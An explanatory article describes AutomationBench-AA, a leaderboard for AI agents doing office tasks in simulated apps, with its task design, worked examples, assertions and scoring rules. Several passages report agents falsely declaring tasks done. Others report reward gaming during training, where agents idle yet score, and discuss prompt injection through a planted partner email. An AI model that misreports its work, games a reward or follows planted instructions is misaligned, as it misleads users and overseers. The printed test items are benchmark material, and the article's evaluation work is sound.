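# AutomationBench-AA: Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for AI agents on office software workflows

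## What was launched in July 2026, and by whom

AutomationBench-AA is a benchmark, with a public leaderboard, for AI agents that do office work in business software. An agent is an AI model that acts by calling software tools over many steps. It gets a request an office worker might get, such as closing a sale or moving a meeting, and carries it out in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and similar programs. When the agent stops, a grading program checks the data in those simulated apps and computes a score.

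Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published the leaderboard on July 6, 2026. Zapier, which sells automation software, wrote the tasks and had released its own benchmark, AutomationBench, in April. According to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), Zapier supplied an unpublished part of its benchmark, and Artificial Analysis ran the models on it and scored them by its own rule. Zapier's own leaderboard uses the same unpublished tasks but a stricter scoring rule. A model can therefore have two quite different scores for the same kind of work, and the suffix "-AA" identifies the one from Artificial Analysis.

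At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 48.6%. By late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon led the live leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, with 79.3%. These scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, so they are not the percentage of tasks completed. A model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a business rule while working on it.

### Artificial Analysis

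Artificial Analysis tests AI models and agents, as well as the cloud services and chips that run them, and says it has benchmarked more than 500 models. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started it in 2023 as a side project. Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and wanted the smallest model that could handle each step. In an interview with the founders, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), he recalled that almost nobody was testing models independently, and that nobody was showing the results alongside speed and price. The website opened in January 2024. Two years later, the company had a little over 20 staff.

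The founders ran every test themselves because AI developers each prompted their own models differently before reporting a score, and those differences can decide a ranking when models are a few percentage points apart. Hill-Smith gave the example of Google, which he said constructed 32 worked examples per topic for Gemini 1.0 Ultra to score above GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

This reason applies less directly to AutomationBench. Zapier was already running competing companies' models through the same tasks, so no developer was grading its own model. Artificial Analysis added a second scoring rule and a finer breakdown of the results. For each model, its leaderboard gives the share of objectives completed, the number of rules broken, and the average turns, tokens and cost per task. It also shows which business functions and apps a model had trouble with.

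Artificial Analysis also brought an audience. According to VentureBeat, developers and companies that buy AI watch its rankings closely. Its public data is free, and it earns money from report subscriptions and private testing. The founders say no one pays to appear on the public site.

Artificial Analysis is best known for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. AutomationBench-AA joined the Index later in 2026, in version 4.3, replacing a test of customer support in a simulated bank. Artificial Analysis cited the new test's wider range of business work and its private tasks, which make it harder to game. AutomationBench-AA carries 5% of the weight, so a model that gains twenty points on it gains one point on the Index. That is a small effect, but the top models on the Index are often only a point or two apart.

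### Zapier and AutomationBench

Zapier connects programs that were not designed to work together. A customer chooses an event in one program to trigger an action in another, such as posting a message to the team in Slack when a new sales lead arrives from Facebook. Most of these programs are SaaS (software as a service) apps, meaning business software that people use over the internet without installing it, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Zapier began in 2011 as a side project and now connects to more than 9,000 apps. It says it has 3.7 million companies as customers and handles over two billion tasks a month.

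Zapier first built AutomationBench for itself. Anna Marie Clifton, Zapier's director of product, explained in *Introducing AutomationBench* (2026) that the company needed to decide which AI models to use across its own operations. Existing tests, which measured whether a model could solve olympiad mathematics or write code, did not help. Zapier wanted to know whether a model could find the right customer record, send the right follow-up and update the right systems without damaging anything else. Clifton announced the public release on April 20, 2026. Model developers could download a set of sample tasks immediately and ask Zapier for a verified score on the private ones.

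Daniel Shepard and Robin Salimans of Zapier wrote the accompanying paper, *AutomationBench* (2026). They justify the new benchmark by comparing it with seven older ones. AppWorld, for instance, makes an agent coordinate several apps, but it tells the agent which interfaces are available and includes no company policies. The τ³-bench family includes policies, but each task stays inside a single application. Shepard and Salimans wanted each task to make the agent work across several apps, find the interfaces itself, and follow rules written in a spreadsheet or an old email. Zapier sells software for this kind of work, and it drew on its customers' use of that software when it wrote the tasks.

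### An email that nobody sent

An invented example, far easier than anything in the benchmark, introduces most of the vocabulary needed to read the leaderboard. An office manager types, "Tell Dana Reyes at the print shop that Thursday's pickup has moved to Friday." A person would open Gmail, write two lines and press send. The agent has no screen or mouse. It works through an API, an interface that lets one program operate another. An API is made up of endpoints, each of which is an address that does one thing. For example, one endpoint in Gmail's API lists the messages in a mailbox, and another sends a message.

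In AutomationBench, the agent has to find the endpoints it needs, using two tools. The first searches the descriptions of about 500 endpoints by keyword and returns the five closest matches. The second sends a request to the endpoint the agent picks. To send an email, for example, the agent searches for something like "send email", reads the results, fills in the recipient and the text, and submits the request.

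Suppose the agent leaves out a required field. The simulated Gmail returns an error code, as the real one would, and doesn't send the message. The agent overlooks the error and reports, "Done! I've let Dana know about Friday." The manager believes this, and Dana comes on Thursday because nobody told her about Friday.

Shepard and Salimans looked at the tasks that three leading models failed and found that, in most of each model's failures, the agent had declared success. Sometimes the cause was a missing message, but often the agent had worked through only part of a list, such as eight sales leads, and then reported as though it had handled every one.

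A common way to grade open-ended work is to use a model judge, a language model that marks another model's output against a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis uses panels of model judges for its tests of written reports and presentations. In Dana's errand, a model judge might detect the missing email if it were given the record of the agent's requests. A grader given only the agent's cheerful closing message would pass the errand.

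Zapier chose final-state grading, which scores only the data left in the apps when the agent stops, not the agent's steps or what it says about them. To check an email, the grading program looks in the sent-mail folder. In Dana's case the folder is empty, so the agent fails, however confident it sounded. An agent that updates a record five times when once would do gets the same score as one that updates it once, but it costs more to run.

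Each automatic yes-or-no check on the data is an assertion. Dana's errand might have three of them:

- The sent-mail folder holds a message to Dana's address.
- That message contains the word "Friday".
- No message about the pickup has gone to anyone else.

The first two are false when the task begins, and the agent has to make them true. Artificial Analysis calls such assertions objectives. The third is a guardrail, which is true at the start and which the agent must keep true. (This differs from the usual meaning of guardrail in AI, a filter that blocks harmful requests.) Without the third check, an agent could make sure it reached Dana by writing to everyone at the print shop. Shepard and Salimans say they included negative checks to prevent this.

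The assertions check for exact strings of text and for particular values in particular fields. No language model judges the email's meaning. Zapier wanted agents that leave identical data behind to always get identical grades, and it wanted to keep one model's opinions from affecting another model's score.

### The size of the test

Artificial Analysis runs 657 tasks, each in one of six business functions: finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales or support. The tasks have nearly 12,000 assertions in total, or about 18 each.

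Artificial Analysis puts the number of apps in the benchmark at 40, while Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives 47. The figure of 47 covers the whole benchmark, including the tasks Zapier has published, and the figure of 40 covers the 657 tasks behind AutomationBench-AA.

Those 657 tasks make up the private set. Zapier has not released them because developers could train a model on them, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how well the model handles new work. Anyone can download a separate public set of 600 tasks, 100 for each function. EvalScope's *AutomationBench*, the guide to running the public set with a general-purpose testing toolkit, warns that scores on this set are only "directional" and will not match the official leaderboard. One reason is that Zapier made the private tasks harder in some extra ways.

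Each task starts in a fresh simulated company with its own customer records, inboxes and spreadsheets, and every model starts from the same data. No live accounts are involved, so an agent's mistakes don't affect real customers. The agent gets a single request and then works alone. In the public version, its standing instructions are not to ask clarifying questions and to make reasonable assumptions where something is missing. If it is unsure which Dana the manager meant, for example, it has to find out from the data or guess.

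It also has a limit of 50 turns. A turn is one reply by the model, which can contain several requests to the apps, so an agent can take well over 50 actions. Shepard and Salimans report that agents rarely reached the limit, which suggests that the failures they saw had causes other than running out of turns.

Artificial Analysis runs each AutomationBench-AA task once per model. It repeats several of its smaller tests three or five times and averages the results, since a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. With 657 tasks, much of that variation should average out. Zapier says scores on its own leaderboard typically vary by no more than 1% from run to run. A gap of several points between two models is therefore unlikely to be due to run-to-run variation, but a gap of a few tenths could well be.

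## One office task, from the request to the final check

Shepard and Salimans print two complete tasks in the appendix to their paper. One is about two meetings that clash, and a patient reader can solve it by hand. They simplified the data for print, so an agent probably has more to sort through. In the other task, about a fire drill, the inbox holds six emails that look relevant and 30 unrelated ones.

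### The request and the company's data

The user reports a scheduling conflict on February 20, 2026, at 2:00 PM, between a Zoom meeting and an event in Google Calendar. The agent must look up the company's meeting priority policy in a spreadsheet and decide which takes priority. It must then "reschedule the loser" by adding the tag [RESCHEDULED] before its title, and post a summary to the Slack channel #ops-updates that names the winner and the loser and gives their IDs.

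Rescheduling here means only relabeling. Nobody asks the agent to choose a new time, and after a perfect run the two meetings still clash.

Zoom and the calendar hold seven entries between them. The times are in UTC, the international reference time.

| App | ID | Title | Start | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 1234567890 | Q1 Product Review – External | 14:00 | Two people from outside the company have registered |
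| Zoom | 1111111111 | Product Review – Internal | 10:00 | "PRIORITY" in the agenda |
| Zoom | 9988776655 | Partner Onboarding – PRIORITY | 15:00 | "PRIORITY" in the agenda; for new outside partners |
| Zoom | 5544332211 | [RESCHEDULED] Q4 Pipeline Review | 14:00 | Internal; already has the tag |
| Calendar | evt_conflict_001 | Executive Strategy Session | 14:00 | The chief technology officer (CTO) and a manager attend |
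| Calendar | evt_other_001 | Team Standup | 09:00 | The team attends |
| Calendar | evt_tz_trap_001 | APAC Sales Sync | 19:00 | "2:00PM PST" in the description |

The spreadsheet contains four priority rules, from highest to lowest:

1. A C-level executive attends (the CTO, CEO, CFO, COO or CIO).
2. The word PRIORITY appears in the agenda or description.
3. People from outside the company attend.
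4. The meeting is internal and has no special flags.

According to a note with the rules, only internal leadership can amend them by email, and staff must ignore requests from external partners.

Gmail has one message, which an outside partner sent the previous afternoon. The partner calls the Q1 Product Review "critical" and wants the company to reschedule the Executive Strategy Session instead. Slack has two empty channels, #ops-updates and #general.

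### How the agent reads and changes the data

At the start, the agent has only the request, its standing instructions and two tools, search and execute. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* confirms that models on AutomationBench-AA use the same interface.

The search tool ranks the endpoint descriptions with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. A description ranks higher the more often it contains the words in the query. Rare words count for more than common ones, and the formula corrects for length so that long descriptions don't rank higher simply because they contain more words. BM25 doesn't match synonyms, so an agent that searches for "postpone" may miss an endpoint that Zoom's documentation describes with the word "update" and have to try another query.

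The execute tool takes a method, an address and a body. The method is the type of action. GET reads data, POST creates something new, and PATCH changes part of an existing record. The address identifies the endpoint and, often, the particular record. The body contains the new data. For example, to rename the Q1 Product Review, the agent sends a PATCH request to the Zoom address that ends in the meeting's ID, with the new title in the body.

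Shepard and Salimans list seven endpoints for this task. Five read data: the Zoom meetings, the list of calendars, the events in one calendar, the inbox, and a range of cells in the spreadsheet. The other two change the Zoom title and post the Slack message. Some calls have to come after others. For instance, the agent can't list the events before it has the calendar's ID, and it shouldn't relabel anything before reading the rules.

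An agent can make several calls in the same turn if they don't depend on each other, so it could request the Zoom meetings, the calendar list and the inbox at once. Models differ in how much they do this. At launch, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 35 calls in 14 turns per task across the whole benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 49 calls in 25 turns.

The addresses lead to Zapier's simulated apps. Each app is a collection of records stored on the testing computer. Zapier defined the records' structure with Pydantic, a Python library that checks whether data has the required form. If the agent changes a title in the simulated Zoom, the next GET request returns the new title. Zapier also copied several awkward features of the real APIs. Long lists come back one page at a time, so an agent that reads only the first page can miss half of the records. A faulty request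 gets an error code in the 400s, and the agent can correct the request and try again.

The simulation leaves out logging in. A real agent would need credentials for all five apps, and working out permissions can be a large part of setting up an automation. Shepard and Salimans also note that their apps don't behave exactly like the commercial products.

The two researchers chose APIs over having the agent operate a screen because screen use takes much more computation. But raw API descriptions are hard for a model to use, and they measured how much this matters in two experiments. One replaced the usual tools with ready-made actions from Zapier's own product, and the other gave the model only the Zapier actions that the task required. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best models in April 2026, fully completed 9.6% of tasks with the usual tools, 12.8% with Zapier's actions and 14.3% with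 only the required actions. Even with that last set, which raised its score by about half, it failed six tasks out of seven. Most of that model's difficulty was in deciding what to do with the data.

Zapier compares the agent to a new hire who finds things out "by looking", though a new hire can usually ask a colleague.

### Working out which meeting loses

The user gives no time zone for "2:00 PM", but it must mean 14:00 UTC, the only start time that appears in both Zoom and the calendar. The APAC Sales Sync is a decoy whose description mentions 2:00 PM Pacific time (22:00 UTC), although the event starts at 19:00 UTC. No Zoom meeting starts at either hour, so an agent that compares the actual start times will leave this event alone.

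Two Zoom meetings start at 14:00, but only the Q1 Product Review – External needs the [RESCHEDULED] tag. The Q4 Pipeline Review already has it, presumably because somebody dealt with that meeting earlier, so an agent that relabels every Zoom meeting at 14:00 will tag it twice. Another likely mistake is relabeling the Product Review – Internal, which has a similar title but starts four hours earlier.

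The agent then has to use the policy to choose between the Q1 Product Review and the Executive Strategy Session. The strategy session falls under the highest rule because the CTO is an attendee, while the product review's two outside registrants only put it under the third. The strategy session therefore takes priority, and the agent has to relabel the product review.

Without the policy, a sensible person could easily decide the other way, because outside partners have set aside time for the product review and meetings with colleagues are usually easier to move. Shepard and Salimans included the policy to test whether an agent follows company rules that conflict with its own judgment of what matters.

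The partner's email could lead the agent to the same wrong answer. The user never mentions email, but the policy gives the agent a good reason to check Gmail, since somebody in leadership might have amended the rules there. The agent finds only the partner's message, which it should disregard because the sender's address is external. An agent that never opens the inbox does just as well on this task, because there is no amendment to miss and the grading program doesn't check whether the agent looked.

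### The eleven assertions

After a correct run, one Zoom meeting has a new title, #ops-updates has one new message, and everything else is as it was. Shepard and Salimans check this with 11 assertions. Five describe what must be true at the end:

- Zoom meeting 1234567890 has the title "[RESCHEDULED] Q1 Product Review – External".
- Calendar event evt_conflict_001 still has the title "Executive Strategy Session".
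- The message in #ops-updates contains "Executive Strategy Session".
- The message in #ops-updates contains 1234567890.
- The message in #ops-updates contains evt_conflict_001.

The other six describe mistakes. The agent fails the assertion if:

- the title of evt_conflict_001 contains [RESCHEDULED];
- Zoom meeting 1111111111 has lost the title "Product Review – Internal";
- Zoom meeting 9988776655 has lost the title "Partner Onboarding – PRIORITY";
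- Zoom meeting 5544332211 has any title other than "[RESCHEDULED] Q4 Pipeline Review";
- calendar event evt_tz_trap_001 has lost the title "APAC Sales Sync";
- #general contains a message.

Two of the 11 assertions overlap. One requires the strategy session to keep its exact original title, and the other requires that the title not contain the tag, which the first already guarantees. An agent that gives in to the partner and relabels the strategy session therefore fails both, and it fails a third because the product review still has its old title.

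Only four of the 11 assertions are false when the task begins, the one about the new Zoom title and the three about the Slack message. Artificial Analysis calls these four objectives and the other seven guardrails. An agent that did nothing would satisfy all seven guardrails, so scores depend heavily on how a scoring rule treats partial success.

All three Slack checks only look for a title or an ID. If the agent writes "the strategy meeting with the CTO" and leaves out the event's title, it fails, even though any colleague would understand. Shepard and Salimans report that models often paraphrase text they were told to include. The checks would also pass a message that included the right titles or IDs but swapped the winner and the loser.

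### The Meridian deal

Zapier's leaderboard page has another example, from the public tasks. A salesperson has closed the "Meridian Corp Platform Deal". The agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the team specified by the company's routing policy. It also has to confirm the customer's tier in a spreadsheet, convert currencies if necessary, and check for open support escalations, meaning serious complaints that the support team hasn't resolved.

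The meeting task mostly tests whether the agent picks the right record and applies the right rule. In the Meridian task, the agent has to combine facts from several places, and a mistake in any of those facts makes the result wrong.

It starts in the company's CRM (customer relationship management system), the database of customers and sales. There are three deals with nearly the same name, for Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. The right one is worth €120,000. A spreadsheet has two exchange rates from euros to dollars, 1.10 from January 10 and 1.30 from January 25, and the agent has to use the newer one:

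€120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000

With the old rate, the notice would state $132,000. The customer's tier also has two entries, Mid-Market in December and Enterprise in January.

The routing policy is in an email somewhere in the inbox. Notices about Enterprise customers go to the executive team, those about Mid-Market customers to the vice president of sales, and those about small businesses to a separate team. If the account has an open escalation rated Critical or High, the support escalation team must also get a notice. Meridian Corp's own account has no such escalation, but its parent account does, and the agent finds it only by following the link from Meridian to its parent company.

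Six assertions decide the result:

- The Meridian Corp deal has the stage "Closed Won".
- The executive team has an email with the deal's name, $156,000 and "Enterprise".
- The support escalation team has an email with the same details.
- The vice president of sales has no win notice.
- The small-business team has no win notice.
- The general sales team has no win notice.

The assertions about unwanted notices correspond to particular mistakes. An agent that relies on the December tier will write to the vice president of sales, and one that uses the tier of a similarly named customer may write to the small-business team. An agent that never found the policy could easily write to the general sales team.

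EvalScope's guide has a longer version of the request. It includes a list of possible recipients, with all five addresses that the assertions check, and an instruction to put the names and amounts in the messages. This instruction makes the exact string checks fairer, since the agent has been told to state the amount. The agent still has to work out which address to use.

This task is open to two criticisms. In the part of the policy that Zapier quotes, the escalation rule applies if "the account" has an open case. A careful employee could take that to mean only the customer's own account and ignore a complaint on the parent account. Also, the six assertions, as Zapier lists them, don't cover the other two Meridian deals, so an agent that marked all three as won would pass despite recording two false sales. The meeting task is stricter about such errors, with a separate assertion for nearly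 every record that an agent might confuse with the right one.

### Company policies and planted instructions

In both tasks, the agent has to follow instructions it finds in a text while working. AI companies train their models to be wary of such instructions because of prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants an instruction in a web page, document or email in the hope that an AI model will carry it out.

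OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives text in attachments and tool results no authority by default. The model should treat any instructions there as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains a similar rule. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but decide what to do based on guidance from the people it is working for.

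A model that applied these rules rigidly might refuse to follow the priority policy in the spreadsheet and score badly for being careful. A benchmark that gave credit for obeying any rule in any document would be worse, because it would reward gullible models. Shepard and Salimans noticed the resemblance to prompt injection and dealt with it in the wording of the requests. Where a task depends on a policy document, the user mentions it, so looking it up is part of the request.

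This solution fits the companies' rules, since OpenAI lets a user or developer pass authority on to a document. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, distinguishes content that is only material for a task from content that has delegated authority to govern it. A document can't acquire that authority by claiming to have it. In the meeting task, the user delegates authority to the spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet's policy passes some of it on to emails from leadership. The partner's email has none, however urgent it sounds. The agent therefore has to follow one text it finds and reject another, which is a better test than either alone.

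Users identify the policy more precisely in some tasks than in others. In the fire-drill request, the user gives the spreadsheet's ID and the worksheet's name. In the meeting request, the user mentions "the meeting priority policy in the spreadsheet". In the Meridian request, the user says only "our routing policy", so the agent has to find the email and judge whether the rules in it are really the company's. The agent passes by following rules it found in an email, which is the behavior an attacker would rely on if they emailed the company fake routing rules.

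A document may be unsound even when the user identifies it precisely. OpenAI describes a user who tells the model to follow the security instructions on a particular page of the company wiki. Somebody has tampered with the page, adding directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give administrator access to outside accounts. OpenAI wants the model to stop and check with the user. In less serious cases, the model may act on its best guess, but it should state its assumption prominently in its final answer.

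An AutomationBench agent can't check with anyone, and it gets no credit for a frank final answer. The standing instructions that EvalScope reproduces for the public tasks also require the agent's messages and records to list only the items it acted on and leave out anything it skipped or rejected. In the meeting task, an agent that followed these instructions would post its summary to #ops-updates without mentioning that the partner had tried to get the CTO's meeting moved, which most managers would want to know.

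## How Zapier built the tasks, and how realistic they are

AI models drafted the AutomationBench tasks from outlines of real workflows, many of which had gone badly for Zapier's customers. Shepard and Salimans then made the drafts harder where models from early 2026 solved them easily. Both decisions affect how well a score measures an agent's ability to do ordinary office work.

### From complaints to tasks

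To find workflows that are difficult to set up, Shepard and Salimans started with negative feedback on Zapier's own Agents service. They took the workflows that came with the complaints and kept only their general structure, without personal or confidential data. They grouped similar workflows and sorted them into the six business functions that Zapier's customers automate most.

Zapier then gave these patterns to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 as inspiration for tasks, and repeatedly reviewed the results for realism, difficulty and variety of apps. All the people and records in the tasks are fictional.

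AutomationBench is a collection of hard cases, so an agent that fails half of it wouldn't necessarily fail half of an office's automations. Zapier advertises the benchmark as "built on real patterns" from more than two billion tasks a month. That description is generous, because customers complain about the workflows that went wrong, and most of the two billion tasks are probably closer to posting a Slack message when a sales lead arrives, which needs no agent.

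Every task had to meet five conditions:

- The agent has to change something in the apps, such as creating a record or applying a label.
- A program can decide from fixed checks whether the result is correct.
- Success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a piece of free text.
- If the task calls for judgment, the agent has to record its decision in the data.
- The agent gets one instruction and then works without further input.

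The rule about judgment lets the benchmark include work such as rating a sales lead. The agent enters a score or moves the lead to a queue, and an assertion checks the entry. This works only when the task's writer can decide the correct answer in advance.

Every task requires a change, so doing nothing is never the right response to a whole request. In an office it sometimes is, for instance when a colleague has already dealt with the matter. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built practice tasks for office agents that also always require a change. Training on these tasks lowered two models' scores by five to eight points on a separate test of declining unnecessary tool calls.

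### Making the tasks harder

Shepard and Salimans wanted few tasks to be easy enough for the smallest models. They ran experiments to find where current models failed, and used the results to harden tasks that were too easy. They added irrelevant records, gave wrong entries names similar to the right ones, and left it unclear which app held a fact. Some facts appear only in the response to a particular tool call. They also wrote strict policies in which one rule overrides another. In the fire-drill task, for example, the two newest emails from the facilities team contain the words "DRAFT" and "SUPERSEDED", and a spreadsheet policy forbids acting on either.

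The private tasks started from a similar mix to the public ones, but Shepard and Salimans hardened them with further techniques. They didn't want a model to do well just because it had learned to avoid a few familiar traps.

### Evidence that the tasks can be solved

In April 2026, the best model completed fewer than 10% of the tasks. The models might have been weak, but some tasks might also have been broken, with a necessary record missing or an assertion that tested for something the model hadn't been asked to do.

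To find out, Shepard and Salimans wrote a hint sheet for each task. It lists the endpoints to call and gives clues about what to put in the requests, but leaves out the actual values, which the agent still has to look up. With the hints, even small models such as Claude Haiku scored around 80–100%. Shepard and Salimans expect large models to score within a few points of 100%.

This is good evidence that, for most tasks, the necessary data exists and a correct run passes. It is weaker evidence that the request alone tells the agent what to do, since a hint can steer the agent toward the writer's intended reading. In the Meridian task, the quoted part of the policy leaves unclear whose complaints count, and a hint to look up the parent company would settle that.

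Jiang and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their own tasks. They admitted a task only if a reference solution passed all of its checks. Even so, 1,324 of 4,662 tasks defeated a mid-sized model in all eight attempts. An AI agent then diagnosed the failures:

| Cause | Share of the unsolved tasks |
|---|---|
| A check demanded something that neither the request nor the rules asked for | 52% |
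| A record, field or tool was missing or inconsistent | 23% |
| The task was sound, but the model couldn't solve it | 25% |

The faulty tasks had looked reasonable. A much smaller share of Zapier's tasks may be faulty, but its hint sheets could miss the same kind of fault.

Shepard and Salimans also made a set of simple tasks, which don't count toward the benchmark score. According to EvalScope's guide, there are 200 of them, each with one or two steps. Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on the simple tasks and 1.5% on the regular ones. The simulated apps therefore work, and a small model can operate them when the instructions are explicit, but this doesn't show that the regular tasks are fair.

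The easier toolsets raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by about half at most. Haiku scored 2.0% with Zapier's ready-made actions and 3.8% with only the actions each task required. This experiment can't distinguish a hard task from a broken one either, because changing the agent's tools doesn't fix a faulty assertion.

The 50-turn limit may also matter more than it did in April, when agents rarely reached it. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, mostly on smaller models, 15.9% of attempts reached the limit.

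The most convincing evidence that the tasks can be solved comes from later models. On Zapier's current leaderboard, which uses the private tasks and no hints, the best model in each business function completes between 43% of the tasks (human resources) and 68% (marketing and operations). An agent can evidently solve those tasks from the request alone. Some of the others may be faulty, but the published checks aren't enough to determine how many.

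### Objections to the benchmark's realism

Shepard and Salimans acknowledge that synthetic tasks may be unrealistic or even impossible. Their main safeguard is that the workflows came from customers, and an experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that the source matters. Jiang and colleagues had collected 3,471 workflow steps from sources such as public automation templates and operating procedures. When they replaced these with steps that a model made up, the mix changed a great deal. Steps that create a record rose from 51 to 371, while replies and updates to helpdesk tickets fell from 302 to 34.

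A model trained on tasks with real steps and real datasets scored 30.3% on AutomationBench. A model trained with made-up steps scored 27.3%, and one trained with made-up data scored 28.0%. Jiang and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so these differences are tentative. Zapier's tasks have the advantage of real workflows, but their company records are made up and are likely to be messy only in the ways their writers thought of.

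Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models found them easy, so the very low first scores were partly by design. The tasks are hardest where the models of early 2026 were weak, which isn't necessarily where office work is hard. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google drafted the tasks, and all three companies compete on the leaderboard. Shepard and Salimans accept that generated data could favor one model over another, but they don't estimate the size of the effect.

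Zapier plans to address remaining weaknesses in later versions, once models can handle the current difficulties. That would keep the benchmark useful for ranking models, but make it less useful to a manager who wants to know how much of the office's work an agent can do, because the test would get harder while the work stayed the same.

Shepard and Salimans say the tasks were too many and too complex to review fully by hand, so they inspected samples and repeated their audits. Sampling is better at catching faults that recur, and faults in generated tasks often do. Jiang and colleagues, for example, traced 997 repairs to 33 root causes. A mistake in a single task could easily go unnoticed, but with 657 private tasks it would change a model's score by only about 0.15 points.

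The lack of a human baseline, which Shepard and Salimans don't discuss, is harder to excuse. An office worker with the same request and nobody to ask would surely fail some tasks, if only by paraphrasing a title that an assertion checks word for word. Without a human score, readers can't tell whether completing 68% of the marketing tasks is better or worse than a competent employee would do.

### Practice on the public tasks

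Anyone can study the 600 public tasks and the simulator that runs them, and Zapier suggests using the fraction of assertions passed as a training signal. Developers can't train models on the answers to the private tasks, but they can still train them on very similar tasks. Three research teams have measured how much this helps.

In *AssetForge*, Liu, Tang and Chen (2026) had AI models write 6,000 new tasks using the benchmark's simulated apps and types of assertion. They compared these with the public tasks in five ways, from exact matches to similarity of meaning, and found no overlap. They then trained a 35-billion-parameter model on another model's work on the new tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model in a similar way, but on tasks that share no apps with AutomationBench.

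In *Object-Oriented Harness*, Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent revise the code around Gemini 3.5 Flash, including its prompts and tools, without changing the model. The agent based its revisions on results from 300 public tasks, and the researchers tested the revised system on the other 300. For each test task, the system could look at an ordinary attempt before choosing a specialized version of the code. Extra attempts with the original code didn't help, so the gain came from what the system had learned on the first 300 tasks.

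The table gives the share of public tasks that each system fully completed.

| Study | Practice material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | New tasks in the benchmark's own simulator | 9.33% | 41.17% |
| Jiang and colleagues | New tasks in other apps | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Half of the public tasks | 25.44% | 37.22% |

Some of this is general skill. The model Jiang and colleagues trained was not trained on AutomationBench's apps, and it also improved from 42.5% to 68.5% on MCP-Mark, which tests agents with another set of tools.

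The model that Liu and colleagues trained carried over less of its improvement. It gained about 32 points on AutomationBench but only 12 on AppWorld's normal tasks and 9 on its harder ones. The tests have different scales and starting points, so the comparison is rough, but part of the gain may well come from familiarity with Zapier's simulator. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 tasks that an AI wrote without ready-made parts from the simulator, and that model reached only 30.33%. Those tasks involved fewer apps and gave the model less text to learn from, which could also explain the difference.

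None of the three teams reports a private-set score for its system. The private set's extra hardening probably reduces the benefit of practice, but a developer that trains heavily on AutomationBench-style tasks could still have an advantage on the leaderboard that its customers wouldn't see in their own systems.

### Reward gaming and version 1.0.6

To find loopholes in its scoring, Zapier also trained agents on the tasks. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the program rewards the wrong thing, the model tends to learn to do that instead of the task.

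*How Zapier Turned AutomationBench Into a Continuous Agent Improvement Loop*, by Prime Intellect, which supplied the training platform, describes one such run. The agent almost stopped sending requests to the apps, yet its reward stayed flat. Without requests, it couldn't email anyone or update a record, so it was getting credit for work it hadn't done.

Guardrails are a likely explanation, because they already pass before the agent does anything. If the reward were the fraction of assertions passed, an idle agent in the meeting task would get more than half the maximum reward without risking a mistake. Prime Intellect doesn't identify the flaw, and its account is a customer story meant to promote its product. But Shepard and Salimans confirm that they strengthened the reward function because the training runs revealed common ways to game it. Neither account describes the fix.

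Shepard and Salimans promised a new version number for major changes to the benchmark. Zapier's leaderboard is now labeled 1.0.6, but it doesn't list what changed.

Shepard and Salimans described two tools in April, but Jiang and colleagues list a third in version 1.0.6. The third tool converts text to Base64, the encoding that Gmail's real API requires for outgoing messages. Zapier may have added it after April, or Shepard and Salimans may have thought it too minor to mention.

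Older scores are hard to use without a list of changes. LLM Reference's *automation bench*, a page that collects published scores, lists a developer-reported score of 30.8% for Moonshot's model Kimi K3 on the public set in July 2026. Liu and colleagues list 46.67% for the same model on the public set of version 1.0.6.

That 16-point difference could come from the new version or from how each tester ran the model. Within version 1.0.6, Jiang and colleagues got 32.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash when the model could see its earlier reasoning after each tool call, and 25.8% when it couldn't. Comparisons are safest when both models ran on the same version and task set with the same settings. An unknown part of the difference between a first-release score and a version 1.0.6 score may come from changes to the test.

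## How one run is scored on two leaderboards

Even with the same version, tasks and settings, a model has two scores because Zapier and Artificial Analysis convert assertion results into scores differently. They agree on perfect runs and on runs that break a guardrail. If the agent does only part of the work without breaking a guardrail, Zapier gives no credit and Artificial Analysis gives some.

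### The two rules

Zapier calls its official measure "task_completed_correctly". For each task:

- score = 1 if every scored assertion passes
- score = 0 otherwise

The average of these scores is simply the percentage of tasks completed.

Artificial Analysis uses the split between objectives and guardrails. If a task has *n* objectives and the agent completes *c* of them:

- score = 0 if the agent breaks any guardrail or the run ends in an error
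- score = *c* ÷ *n* otherwise

The AA score is the unweighted mean of the 657 task scores, so an objective in a task with two objectives is worth five times as much as one in a task with ten. A guardrail counts as broken only if its check fails when the agent stops. An agent that puts the tag on the wrong Zoom meeting and then restores the old title loses no points.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a stricter figure, Tasks Completed, which is the share of tasks in which the agent completes every objective and breaks no guardrail. This figure can never exceed the AA score, because a completed task adds 1 to both totals, while any other task adds 0 to Tasks Completed and 0 or more to the AA score. The two figures are equal only if every uncompleted task adds 0 to the AA score.

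The two scores can be far apart. If every task had four objectives and a model always completed three of them cleanly, its AA score would be 75%, but it would have completed no tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an AA score of 68.5% and completed 41.6% of the tasks in a run that Artificial Analysis reported when it added the benchmark to its Intelligence Index. That AA score is equivalent to full credit on about 450 tasks. Astra completed about 273 tasks and earned the equivalent of another 177 in partial credit on the remaining 384, an average of 0.46 per uncompleted task.

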